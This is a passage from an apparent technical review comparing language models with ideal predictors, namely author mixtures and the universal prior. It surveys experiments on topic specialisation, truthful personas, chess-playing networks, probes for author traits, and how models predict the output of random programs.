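D(K − 1) / (2NT).

Each topic accounts for NT/D tokens of the corpus, and a learner can estimate that topic's probabilities only from those tokens. Specialising therefore takes many more than DK tokens.

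The generalising predictor, which Cagnetta and Christensen call the in-context predictor, is much simpler. A network has to learn how the count of each word affects the probability of each next word, which takes K² numbers however many topics there are. The cost is K²/(2NT), and the rule becomes worth learning once this is less than G, the amount by which the rule beats guessing all words with equal probability. Comparing the two amounts of text, the general rule comes first if

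D is much greater than K / (2G).

For example, take a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 tokens. G is about 0.23 nats, so the threshold is about 70 topics. The general rule should appear after about 17 documents, and specialisation should begin at around 128 documents, when the corpus has as many tokens as there are numbers to learn (16,384). Cagnetta and Christensen trained a one-layer transformer in this setting. As the corpus grew, the loss on new topics first fell towards the ideal for unseen topics, then rose as the network specialised. The specialisation curves for networks with other vocabularies and numbers of topics coincided when plotted against NT/DK.

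They conclude that a network will always give up the general rule as the corpus grows, unless something limits its size or its training. Whether web text is anywhere near this point depends on how many sources it has. Suppose every writer has their own word frequencies over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. For a million writers, DK is 50 billion, which is small next to a corpus of a trillion tokens. For a billion writers it is 50 trillion, and the network would have to use a general rule for most of them. These numbers are only a guide. Real writers share most of their habits, so there is less to learn about each one, and they produce sentences, not random draws from a list of words. The experiments also make every topic equally common, whereas on the web a few sources write a great deal and most people write very little. A network could well specialise in the prolific sources and generalise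 over the rest.

### Sources that never repeat

A corpus can also have so many sources that storing them is pointless. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 150 billion tokens of machine-generated text, none of it in a human language. Each sequence came from a new source, a small random network of a few dozen units. At every step the units updated one another by randomly chosen equations, with some noise, and the signs of eight of them determined one byte.

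They then gave the network Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, without any further training. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the same as random guessing, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. The figures aren't comparable across languages, since a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. The network also compressed source code to 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for a strong conventional compressor.

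So a predictor can do fairly well on human text without earlier training on human writing, provided that its prior is broad and it sees enough text. A million bytes is the length of a long novel, and a network already trained on English doesn't need to read that much to learn the language. The bound on mixtures leads us to expect that a predictor with a broad prior will need this extra text. The prior also contained a little knowledge of human writing, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their generator according to how well the resulting networks predicted natural text.

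### Speakers who tell the truth

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, built a corpus of arithmetic in which some speakers are more reliable than others. Unlike the sources described so far, these speakers can be right or wrong. Each invented operator has two interpretations, and the researchers label one of them true at random. If the true one is addition and the false one subtraction, a truthful speaker will usually write that 3 and 2 give 5, and an untruthful speaker will usually write that they give 1. Every equation begins with a token that identifies the speaker.

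Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on two versions of the corpus, each with four speakers, and then trained probes to detect whether the network was about to give a true answer. In one version, two speakers use the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time and the other two use it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, all four are truthful, but each about different operators. The probes worked better and more consistently on new operators when the corpus had a group of generally truthful speakers.

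They also tested whether a network could extend a speaker's habits to a new subject. Four speakers appeared in training with only three operators, and the network then had to complete their equations with a fourth. When the rest of the corpus contained a truthful group, the network gave true answers for the speaker who had been truthful on the three operators and false ones for the speaker who had not. Without such a group, it gave false answers even for the truthful speaker, apparently because the most similar speaker seen with the fourth operator in training happened to be wrong about it.

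An author mixture would be expected to give this result if it had an extra level, in which each speaker belongs to a type and the type predicts opinions that speaker has not yet expressed. Whoever was speaking, probes on the activations just before the answer recovered the true answer 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time. They did far worse on the answer to an unrelated operation. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one according to the speaker.

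In the corpus with two truthful and two untruthful speakers, though, "true" is only a label for what one group says. As with the town of liars, swapping "true" and "false" throughout would give a corpus of the same kind, and this corpus has nothing like the instrument in the three-witnesses example. Joshi and colleagues mention two more differences between their corpus and real text: the speaker's name is always given, and true answers are exactly as easy to compute as false ones.

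In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) generated a corpus in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A one-layer transformer trained on this corpus could lower its loss by using whether earlier statements were true to predict whether later ones would be. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones. This order makes sense, because a network must know some facts before it can use them to estimate how reliable a document is.

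If true answers are easier to compute than false ones, a preference for short programs might favour the truth even when both are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The predictor with the lowest expected loss on such a corpus gives the correct solution a probability of exactly one half. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a consistent false rule.

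Earlier studies measured a network's preference for correct solutions by comparing each one with a single wrong solution and counting how often the network gave the correct one a higher probability. But if an error can take 12 forms, a network that merely copies the corpus's frequencies could give the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 4%, and the correct one would win every comparison. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the possible errors. On this measure, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability against random errors. The old measure had given 87%. Smaller networks showed no preference for the correct solution on the new measure.

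In the main experiments, when the false rules were consistent, networks of all sizes gave the correct solution a share slightly below half, mostly because the false solutions were shorter. In a further test with networks of up to three billion parameters, the errors followed a learnable pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to about seven points below half. Krestnikov had argued in an earlier version that the preference for truth comes from compression, but withdrew the two experiments meant to show this because neither did once all the errors were counted. The networks did favor the correct solution over one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, and Krestnikov cannot explain why. This is a single-author preprint about school mathematics, but the main result fits both ideal predictors. Consistent errors are as easy to learn as the truth, so a predictor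 needs something other than frequency to tell them apart.

### A fact that no document states

World variables matter most when many documents depend on the same fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can recover such a fact when each document gives little of the evidence. They gave five real places (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) invented names such as "City 50337" and wrote about 5,000 short documents on each. A typical document gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. They added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single document gave away the answer.

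The distance from one known city places the unknown city on a circle around it. Distances from two known cities leave at most two possible points, and a third usually determines which is correct. A predictor could instead store the distance between each pair of cities, and it would do well on the training documents without ever locating the unknown city.

Treutlein and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further (fine-tuned it) on these documents and then asked it which city City 50337 was. It gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over the five cities. When asked what people eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%. It did this without writing out any reasoning or having any of the documents in its prompt. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when up to 200 of the documents were put in its prompt instead, so it had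 probably identified the cities during fine-tuning and not when it answered.

Other tasks involved weaker evidence. In one, each document reports a single toss of a named coin that lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and telling these biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 by the probability each copy gave to each bias. The task most like an author mixture used two arithmetic rules, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3". Each document showed three examples of one rule without naming it. The models learned to predict the documents almost perfectly, but they did poorly, though better than chance, when asked to pick the two rules from a list. A model can thus predict a mixture very well and still identify its components poorly.

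These models are now several generations old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all the tasks where the researchers compared them, and it cut the average distance error for cities from about 280 km to about 180 km, so the failures are probably a poorer guide to current models than the successes. The experiment cannot show how a network comes to have world variables in the first place. GPT-3.5 already contained information about where Paris was and what Parisians eat, and the fine-tuning only had to attach a new name to it. The 5,000 documents on each place also shared a subject and much the same form, whereas a web corpus scatters its evidence among billions of pages on other subjects, some of them wrong.

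## Author variables and world variables found inside trained models

Chess games give researchers human text whose subject a program can check. A game record lists the moves in order, which is enough to work out where every piece stands. The players are the authors, and their strength affects what they write, though the list of moves doesn't state it. Chess sites measure strength with Elo ratings, in which a higher number means a stronger player.

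Write s for the position on the board and r for the player's rating. If the earlier moves matter only through these two, the ideal prediction is

P(next move | moves so far) = Σ P(r | moves so far) × P(next move | s, r), summed over all r.

Suppose that strong players play a certain move 60% of the time and weak players 20%, and that the two groups are equally common. A predictor that ignores strength gives the move a probability of 40%. One that is rightly 80% sure the player is strong gives it 52%, which on average saves only about 0.04 bits. Knowing the position saves far more, because without it a predictor can't tell which moves are legal.

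### Networks that see only the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks learned only to predict the next character in a game's record. Karvonen gave them no ratings, rules or picture of a board. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the network was not just copying games from its training data.

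Karvonen then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict which piece, if any, stood there. On 10,000 new games, the best probes on the larger network classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights classified 74.7% correctly, presumably because many squares are usually empty or still hold the piece that started there.

Ratings were harder to read. A probe that estimated White's rating between turns 25 and 35 was off by 150 points on average, against 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so guessing near the middle already works fairly well. Karvonen therefore switched to the easier task of classifying players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was correct 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% for one on the untrained network.

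So the network holds information about both the author and the subject matter. Strictly, the world here is the rules of chess, which every game depends on, and the position is a state of affairs that a single game describes. Probes for the position did best at layer 12 of 16, and probes for the player's rating did best at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the position and some candidate moves while separately estimating the player's strength, and that this estimate then affects which move it picks. The probe results are consistent with this suggestion, but Karvonen did not test it directly.

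Karvonen tested whether the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves. The test subtracts the probe's vector for a piece the network is about to move, on that piece's square, from the network's activations, and leaves the game record unchanged. If the network uses the representation, its new moves should be legal on a board without the piece. Across 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of moves that were legal on such a board from 40.5% to 92.0%. It also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

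To change the network's playing strength, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. From the normal starting position, the network's win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference instead cut the win rate to 11.9%, but many kinds of damage would make a network play worse.

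Games that begin with 20 random moves give better evidence. Adding the difference raised the network's win rate in these games from 16.7% to 43.2%, and an intervention that only damaged the network would be unlikely to do that. A natural explanation is that the network treats the random moves as evidence of weak players and so predicts more weak moves, as an author mixture would. Karvonen's rating probe also classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled, but its only possible outputs were "low" and "high", so it could not indicate that no real player plays this way.

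Even so, the variable may describe the moves rather than the player. In ordinary games weak players make more poor moves, so a network that only tracked the errors so far would pass the same tests. Similarly, Andreas's small network could have represented an author's type or only a record of what the author had listed.

### One position at eleven ratings

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a person of a given rating would make. Maia-2 receives the position and both players' ratings as inputs, so it computes only the factor P(next move | s, r), whereas Karvonen's networks also had to estimate the author's rating, r, from the moves. This lets researchers hold the position fixed and change only the rating.

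Jiao and colleagues wrote programs that check a chess position for 172 concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces or whether a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders. They trained separate probes for each concept at each of eleven rating levels. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first of the network's two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest, so the rating changes the representation of the position only slightly.

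This stability is less surprising given that part of the network processes the position before the rating has any effect, and that all 172 concepts are facts about the current board. The concepts don't cover planning several moves ahead, where activations at low and high ratings might differ more.

The researchers then asked whether the activations at low ratings contain enough information to choose a strong move. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. They retrained only the network's output layer to pick the best move, with a separate layer for each of 71 concepts. For ratings below 1200, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The starting figure is low because the researchers chose positions where Maia-2 fails at low ratings, so it does not reflect Maia-2's play in general.

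An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating scored 80.0% on activations from the lowest, so it had not simply learned to decode low-rated activations. It also did not play better in general, since on positions that involved other concepts it did worse than the original layer at every rating band except the lowest.

The retrained layers saw the right answers during training, so the result shows what one can recover from the activations, not how Maia-2 itself adapts to a rating. The original output layer is the same for every rating, and the rating enters earlier, so the change in behaviour must begin before that layer. Jiao and colleagues also amplified internal features that tend to be active when a concept is present, without retraining any layer. This raised accuracy at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified randomly chosen features,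 while the probes' accuracy changed by less than one point on average.

These results support the view that the network represents the position separately from the player. It represents the position in nearly the same way at every rating, and the rating mostly changes how that representation affects the predicted move. A network that stored a separate model of chess for each rating could predict equally well, but probes trained at one rating would be less likely to transfer to another.

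### Traits of the people who write

Ordinary text carries plenty of information about who wrote it, although, unlike in chess, no program can list everything the text refers to and the author has no Elo rating. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes eight copies of GPT-2, each trained on one author's work. Each copy predicted its own author's unseen writing better than the other seven did. Models trained only on function words, such as "the" and "of", also learned some information about each author, though less.

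*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities of a single pretrained model to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another. The method identifies authors without training on labelled examples, and it works better with larger models. A predictor's probabilities therefore depend on an author's style even when nobody has asked about the author.

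Models can also name a writer's traits when asked. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), researchers removed names from résumés and added markers such as languages and hobbies. Models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages listed, and gender mostly from hobbies and other activities. Without the markers, they identified both poorly.

It is harder to establish whether a trait appears in the activations when nobody mentions it. A much-cited 2024 study trained probes on Llama-2-Chat, a chatbot by Meta, and predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status with 94% to 98% accuracy. But the conversations were written by chatbots playing users with known traits. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used the conversations of real study participants. Its probes beat simple baselines in only some of the later layers, and their accuracy was low.

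In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of a probe's score comes from the text itself. Garg compared published probes with classifiers trained on simple descriptions of the input, without any language model. A probe that does no better than such a classifier gives no evidence that the network has computed anything.

One comparison concerns Othello-GPT, a network other researchers trained on random games of Othello. In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, so a player must track the flips to know the current state of the board. Garg's classifier took into account who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. The table gives accuracies.

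| Variable | Probe | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| User's gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| User's education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| User's social status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

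The evidence that models represent the Othello board holds when the squares are labelled from the point of view of the player to move, as Karvonen's chess squares were. The evidence that they represent truth also holds, because wording cues learned from statements about numbers don't help in judging statements about Spanish translations. Spelling alone explains 61% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, and probes on Llama-2 recover most of the rest. But for places within New York City, the probes do no better than spelling.

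Counts of words and short letter sequences predict the user traits as well as the published probes do, because the chatbots wrote the conversations to show those traits. Some of the signal also depends on which chatbot played the user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by one chatbot and tested it on those of another, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Garg points out that these results neither establish nor rule out a representation of the user.

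Karvonen's rating probe has not faced a test of this kind. It was compared with an untrained network, which is a weaker baseline than a classifier built on the moves themselves. Strong players may choose different openings from weak ones, for example, so simple counts of moves might predict ratings fairly well.

### Readable variables that do not affect the output

A network computes its activations from the text, so they can encode almost anything that can be inferred from the text, including much that has no effect on the next word. A probe trained on labels will find the labelled variable if the activations encode it, even if no later layer uses it.

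A poor probe score is just as ambiguous. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's accuracy depends on how many examples it has and what share of the inputs carry any evidence, as well as on the network. If only one text in ten gives a clue to the writer's gender, a perfect probe scores 55% on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) describes a trait that a probe can detect but the network does not appear to use. Requests to a small Llama model ended with a man's or a woman's name. A probe identified the name's gender with up to 72% accuracy, but the name did not affect the model's answers. The style of the request was easier for a probe to detect and did affect the answers.

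The variable in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock trained probes on six open models, both in their original form and after further training as assistants. A typical probe would rank a human text and an AI text correctly about 83% of the time for short chat messages and 97% for newspaper articles. Simple word counts ranked them at least as accurately.

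The models' own answers mostly did not reflect this information. In some cases they were reversed, rating human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Further training made the answers less accurate on average. There was also no single "AI author" variable. Probes trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages worse than chance, because some features that mark AI writing in one kind of text mark human writing in the other. The texts are private, so others cannot repeat this part of the study.

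Laubrock measured only the networks' answers about who wrote a passage, so the result does not prove that the networks ignore authorship when they predict text. A network could use cues to the author when choosing the next word and still fail to use them when asked who wrote the passage.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) separately tests whether a network arranges groups of people as they differ in real life. Robbani measured how far apart the answers of 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, were in Pew Research Center surveys. The prompt named each group, so Mistral-7B, an open language model, did not have to infer it. Distances between the groups in the model's activations correlated with the survey distances at up to 0.63.

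The arrangement had little influence on the model's predictions of survey answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt with another changed these predictions by less than 2% of their error. Robbani found places where editing the activations changed the output, but the clearest case was for a type of group whose arrangement matched the surveys poorly. Finding that a model represents groups faithfully therefore does not show that it uses that representation to predict their members' opinions.

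### One vector for each person

Probes need researchers to name the trait in advance. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) avoids this by learning a vector of 128 numbers for each person from their posts, with no mention of personality in the training. Each vector starts out random. Training adjusts it to lower a language model's loss on that person's posts, and to make that loss lower than another person's vector would give, while the model's weights stay fixed. A small added network turns the vector into input that the model reads before the prompt.

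For people outside the training set, a second network estimates a vector from their posts, and half a minute of adjustment improves it. Cho and Cheong then asked the model questions such as what it would do in the first ten minutes of a party where it knew only one person. They scored the answers with classifiers trained on real people's posts.

The average score on the four two-way categories of the Myers-Briggs (MBTI) personality test was 0.782. The score is the probability of ranking a person who has a trait above one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. With another person's vector, the average was 0.468. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, could also use the vectors after the researchers trained a new connecting network, but it scored only 0.592, against 0.492 with another person's vector.

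The result is weak on the Big Five traits, which have better support among psychologists. The Myers-Briggs labels are self-reports from a forum, and the classifiers may respond to topics or vocabulary as well as to personality. A probe can find a direction for each Myers-Briggs category, but none of the ten directions along which people's vectors vary most correlates significantly with any category. The author variables that help most with prediction may therefore have no familiar names.

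As with Maia-2's ratings, the researchers supply the vector; the model doesn't produce it. The experiment shows that a model can write differently for different people, but not that it forms such a vector when it reads their posts. One comparison method comes closer to testing this by putting five of a person's posts in the prompt and leaving the model to infer the rest. It scored 0.656, against 0.556 with no information about the person, so the model learned something from the posts, but less than it got from the fitted vector.

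### Why two variables do not imply a universal prior

The chain rule lets us describe any corpus in terms of a world, authors and documents, but a network need not compute that way. Finding separate author and world variables inside a network is therefore evidence that it models the two separately. The evidence is strongest in chess, where edits to Karvonen's networks changed their output and Maia-2's representation of the position persisted when the player changed. It is weaker in language, where the studies that read author traits most accurately either told the model the trait or used text written to display it.

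Both accounts of the ideal predictor would lead us to expect the variables that Karvonen found, so the finding does little to favor one over the other. The universal prior includes programs that track a chessboard and estimate ratings, and an author mixture whose authors look at the board does the same calculation. The accounts differ over the weight that each hypothesis gets, which the probes do not measure.

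Hardly anyone plays chess by always choosing the legal move that comes first in alphabetical order, but a program that already contains the rules of chess needs little more to describe a game in which both players do this. The universal prior therefore predicts such a game better than a mixture of human players does, just as it predicts a document that starts at the 5,000th digit of pi better than a mixture of authors does.

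Researchers could probe for this rule only if someone thought of it and labelled games that follow it. They have labels for ratings, squares and genders, so those are the variables they find. A network might also give weight to many rules that no person follows, and probes for authors and positions would not detect them.

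## Tests on sequences generated by programs

To test whether a language model gives weight to rules that no person follows, researchers can run a short program, show the model the first part of the output and measure its log loss on the rest. If language models approximate the universal prior, they should predict such a sequence well even if nobody has written it down.

### What each account predicts

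In some sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, a fixed table determines each digit from the two before it. Stating the table's nine entries takes about 14 bits, and stating the two starting digits and the type of rule takes about 6 more. In a suitable language, a program for such a sequence is therefore about 20 bits long. The universal prior for a computer that uses this language has a total loss of at most about 20 bits on the sequence, however long the sequence is.

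An author mixture's loss on a sequence depends on who might write it. People write out repeating blocks, number puzzles and the output of their own programs, so the mixture includes authors for some rules. If a rule has no author, the mixture can only predict its digits as random typing, and it loses 1.58 bits per digit, or about 406 bits over 256 digits. Adding an author who runs random programs would fix this, but it would also make the mixture the universal prior of some computer.

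A language model has also learned from web text, so it is fairer to compare it with a universal prior already updated on that text. One of this prior's hypotheses is that people wrote nearly every document but one in a billion is the raw output of a random program. If a corpus of a billion documents contains no such output, this hypothesis loses only about 1.4 bits relative to the hypothesis that people wrote everything. Under the first hypothesis, our sequence takes 30 bits for being such a rare kind of document and 20 for the program. Even if stating the hypothesis takes another 50 bits, the total is about 100 bits. Encoding the sequence as the work of a random typist takes more than that after about 65 digits.

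The updated universal prior can therefore start as badly as an author mixture, but its loss levels off. Twenty digits are too few to distinguish the two. A test has to run long enough to show whether the loss levels off, and it has to use sequences whose rules are short to program but rare in human writing.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Nobody can compute the universal prior, but one can sample from it by feeding coin tosses to a universal computer. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train LSTMs and transformers to predict, symbol by symbol, the output of random programs in a tiny programming language. A network that learned this perfectly would make the same predictions as the universal prior.

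There are infinitely many programs, and some run or print forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues capped the programs' length, running time and output length. They prove that the frequencies in the training data approach the universal prior as the caps rise and the data grow. For the network's predictions to approach it too, the network must be able to represent that distribution and must learn it in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe these assumptions as unrealistic.

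Few random programs print anything interesting. Choosing each instruction with a simple statistical model, instead of uniformly at random, produced 137 times as many interesting programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the resulting prior is still universal, because it is the universal prior of a different computer. Sterkenburg found a similar result for other sources of randomness.

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, so "Learning Universal Predictors" checks its training method on sources for which the ideal predictor is known. In these sources, the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous ones. The largest networks trained on such sequences matched the ideal predictor over 256 symbols. Over 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the transformers failed badly. In a separate experiment, large transformers trained on program output transferred what they had learned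 to other tasks. Larger networks generally did better.

These experiments show that networks can learn broad predictive strategies from program output, but not that they learn them from human text. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and related work and argues that they can do so from human text too. It argues that code, mathematics and prose come from such varied sources that training on them approximates universal prediction. The paper cites Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained only on text. Used as a compressor, Chinchilla reduced image data to 48.0% of its original size, against 61.7% for PNG, and audio to 21.0%, against 30.3% for FLAC.

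That is hard to explain if the model's only hypotheses are people writing prose. But photographs and recordings are not the output of short programs, and much of their regularity is statistical, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours. The percentages also leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the gigabyte of test data.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between language models and the universal prior is still large and will never reach zero. They also cite Falck and colleagues, who found that language models violate a condition that Bayesian predictors meet on exchangeable data. The condition is that a predictor's current probability for an event equals the average of the probabilities it expects to give later. The language models' probabilities drifted instead.

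### GPT-2 on the output of random programs

In 2025 a theoretical computer scientist spent a week on the reverse question, whether networks trained on human text can predict the output of random programs. The experiment used DeepMind's sampler to produce 10,000 binary sequences and compared GPT-2 models of several sizes with a transformer trained on program output. It gave GPT-2 each sequence as comma-separated 0s and 1s and kept only the probabilities for 0 and 1, rescaled to add up to 1. The baselines were Markov models, which predict each digit from the few before it.

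The specially trained transformer had the lowest loss, but not by much. All the GPT-2 models easily beat the Markov models. Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, though they seemed to do slightly better on long sequences, perhaps because they take longer to identify the kind of text they are predicting.

The experimenter designed the test to try to falsify the idea that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, but the results did not falsify it. The specially trained transformer's lead may be narrow partly because it trained for only 52,000 steps, compared with DeepMind's 500,000. A bigger problem is that random programs mostly print simple sequences, such as one repeated block. People write those too, so an author mixture would also predict them well. Sequences that short programs can produce but that are unfamiliar to people would be more informative,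 and an average over all 10,000 sequences does not separate them out.

### Whether lower loss leads to the universal prior

Wan and Mei offer a mathematical reason to expect language models to do well on these tests. For any text x, they construct programs that contain

- the language model itself,
- a compressed version of x, which takes about as many bits as the model's total log loss on x,
- the number of tokens to decompress, and
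- a random seed, from which the model continues the text after x.

Each seed gives a program that prints x, and adding up 2^−length over these programs gives a quantity M̄(x). Because they all print x, M̄(x) is at most M(x), the universal prior's probability for x. Training lowers the log loss, which shortens the programs and raises M̄(x). Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates the universal prior, and that the model's next-token probabilities approximate Solomonoff's predictions.

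The model's weights take billions of bits, which would make these programs extremely long. Wan and Mei avoid this by building the weights into the universal computer. One can do the same for any predictor, so this step is open to Sterkenburg's objection that any computable method approximates Solomonoff's on a suitable computer.

Their derivation also implies that M̄ falls behind. It gives

M̄(next token | x) ≈ t² / (4(t + 1)²) × P(next token | x),

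where t is the number of tokens so far and P is the model's own probability. Wan and Mei point out that the fraction cancels when one rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. But without rescaling, M̄ loses about two bits more than the model on every token. The universal prior never falls more than a fixed number of bits behind the model, because the model is one of its hypotheses. The gap between M̄ and M therefore grows with the text. The two bits come from how Wan and Mei estimate the length of the compressed text, and a good compressor needs only a few extra bits for the whole text. Correcting this would put M̄ within a modest number of bits of the model, but that only restates that the universal prior contains the model.

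Hector Zenil, who works on algorithmic complexity, and two co-authors reply to Wan and Mei in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Their main point is that the training objective only fits the conditional probabilities it is given. If text comes from a distribution P and a model predicts with R, then

expected log loss = H(P) + D(P, R).

H(P) is the loss of a predictor that uses the exact probabilities in P, and D is the model's excess loss, which is zero only when R equals P. The formula contains no list of programs and no extra weight for short ones. The best R is close to the universal prior when P is the output of random programs, and it is the mixture of sources behind web text when P is web text.

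Zenil and colleagues add that a rising lower bound on M(x) need not approach M(x), because many other programs also print x. In a later version of their paper, Wan and Mei assume at the prediction stage that M̄ is already close to M. Zenil and colleagues therefore see the two results as compatible, and they accept that a network might still learn something like Solomonoff induction.

I think the reply is right about the objective. But errors on sequences that almost never occur in the training data barely affect the loss, so the formula doesn't determine what a network does with them. That depends mostly on the network's design and training. *Proof idea* sketches a different route to Solomonoff induction, through Bayesian learning over a transformer's possible weights. Running a transformer repeatedly can imitate a universal computer with limits on program length, time and memory, so by this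 argument Bayesian learning over the weights is a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. The sketch relies on existing proofs that its author considers slightly flawed, and ordinary training at most approximates Bayesian learning.

A small experiment by Zenil and colleagues also complicates the case for preferring short programs. They drew up 11,250 rules for generating binary sequences, showed several predictors the first 16 bits of 48 sequences and scored their guesses for the next 64. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% right. Averaging over the rules that fitted the 16 bits got 65% right when shorter programs had more weight, and 75% when every rule had equal weight.

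### Twenty-six models against a simple code

Zenil and colleagues also report measurements from their companion study of 26 versions of open language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. To make an exact comparison possible, they replaced the set of all programs with a list of 177,591 that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The list contains the three constant sequences, every repeating block of two to five digits, and every rule that determines the next digit from the last one or two.

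A program's length depends on how much it has to specify. Printing 1 forever takes 3.58 bits, repeating the block 01 takes 6.17, and a rule that uses the last two digits takes 20.43. The mixture over the list gives each program a weight proportional to 2^−length, so a program that prints a constant sequence has about 117,000 times the weight of a rule that uses the last two digits.

The researchers compared the models with a reference code named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, or KT. A code in this sense is a predictor used for compression. KT only counts digits. If a digit has come up c times in t digits, KT gives it the probability

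(c + 1/2) / (t + 3/2).

This is nearly the rule of the generalising predictor in the urn experiments, and it also ignores order. KT loses about 5.6 bits in total on 24 zeros in a row. On 24 digits alternating between 0 and 1, it loses about 29 bits, because it uses only the counts of zeros and ones, which are about equal. The mixture over programs loses at most 5.9 bits on the alternating sequence.

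KT is therefore easy to beat when the digits follow a pattern, but hard to beat when they don't. A predictor that looks for patterns may find an apparent one in random digits and predict much worse than KT when the pattern fails to continue. Including KT as one of the hypotheses in a mixture limits this loss. If KT has weight 0.10, the mixture can fall at most 3.32 bits behind it. The researchers built such a mixture and measured an excess of 3.316 bits.

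None of the 26 models stayed within 3.32 bits of KT on every sequence. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind KT, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128. Giving all three digits equal probability loses only 38 bits in total over 24 digits, so the median model gave high probability to wrong digits on its worst sequence.

### What failing the bound rules out

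A model that is 36.5 bits behind KT cannot be a mixture that gives KT a weight above 2^−36.5, or about one in 100 billion, but it could be a mixture that gives KT less weight. The universal prior includes KT, because KT is computable, but KT's weight need not be as high as 0.10. If the shortest program for KT took 100 bits on some computer, the bound would allow that computer's universal prior to fall about 100 bits behind KT. So a 36.5-bit gap does not show that a model differs from every universal prior.

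The bound does not test for a preference for short programs either. KT alone would pass with an excess of zero, although it considers no programs. The mixture over the 177,591 programs alone would fail completely, because it gives zero probability to any sequence that none of them prints. The 3.32 bits come from the weight the researchers gave KT.

Whether the excess stops growing is more informative. The researchers extended the sequences to 256 digits for six models. For the three that had been closest to the bound, the excess settled at about 7 to 13 bits, and their worst sequence was random digits. For the other three, the excess kept growing, by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 with each doubling of the length. If this growth continued forever, no mixture that includes KT, and therefore no universal prior, could match those models. But tests on 256 digits cannot show that it would continue.

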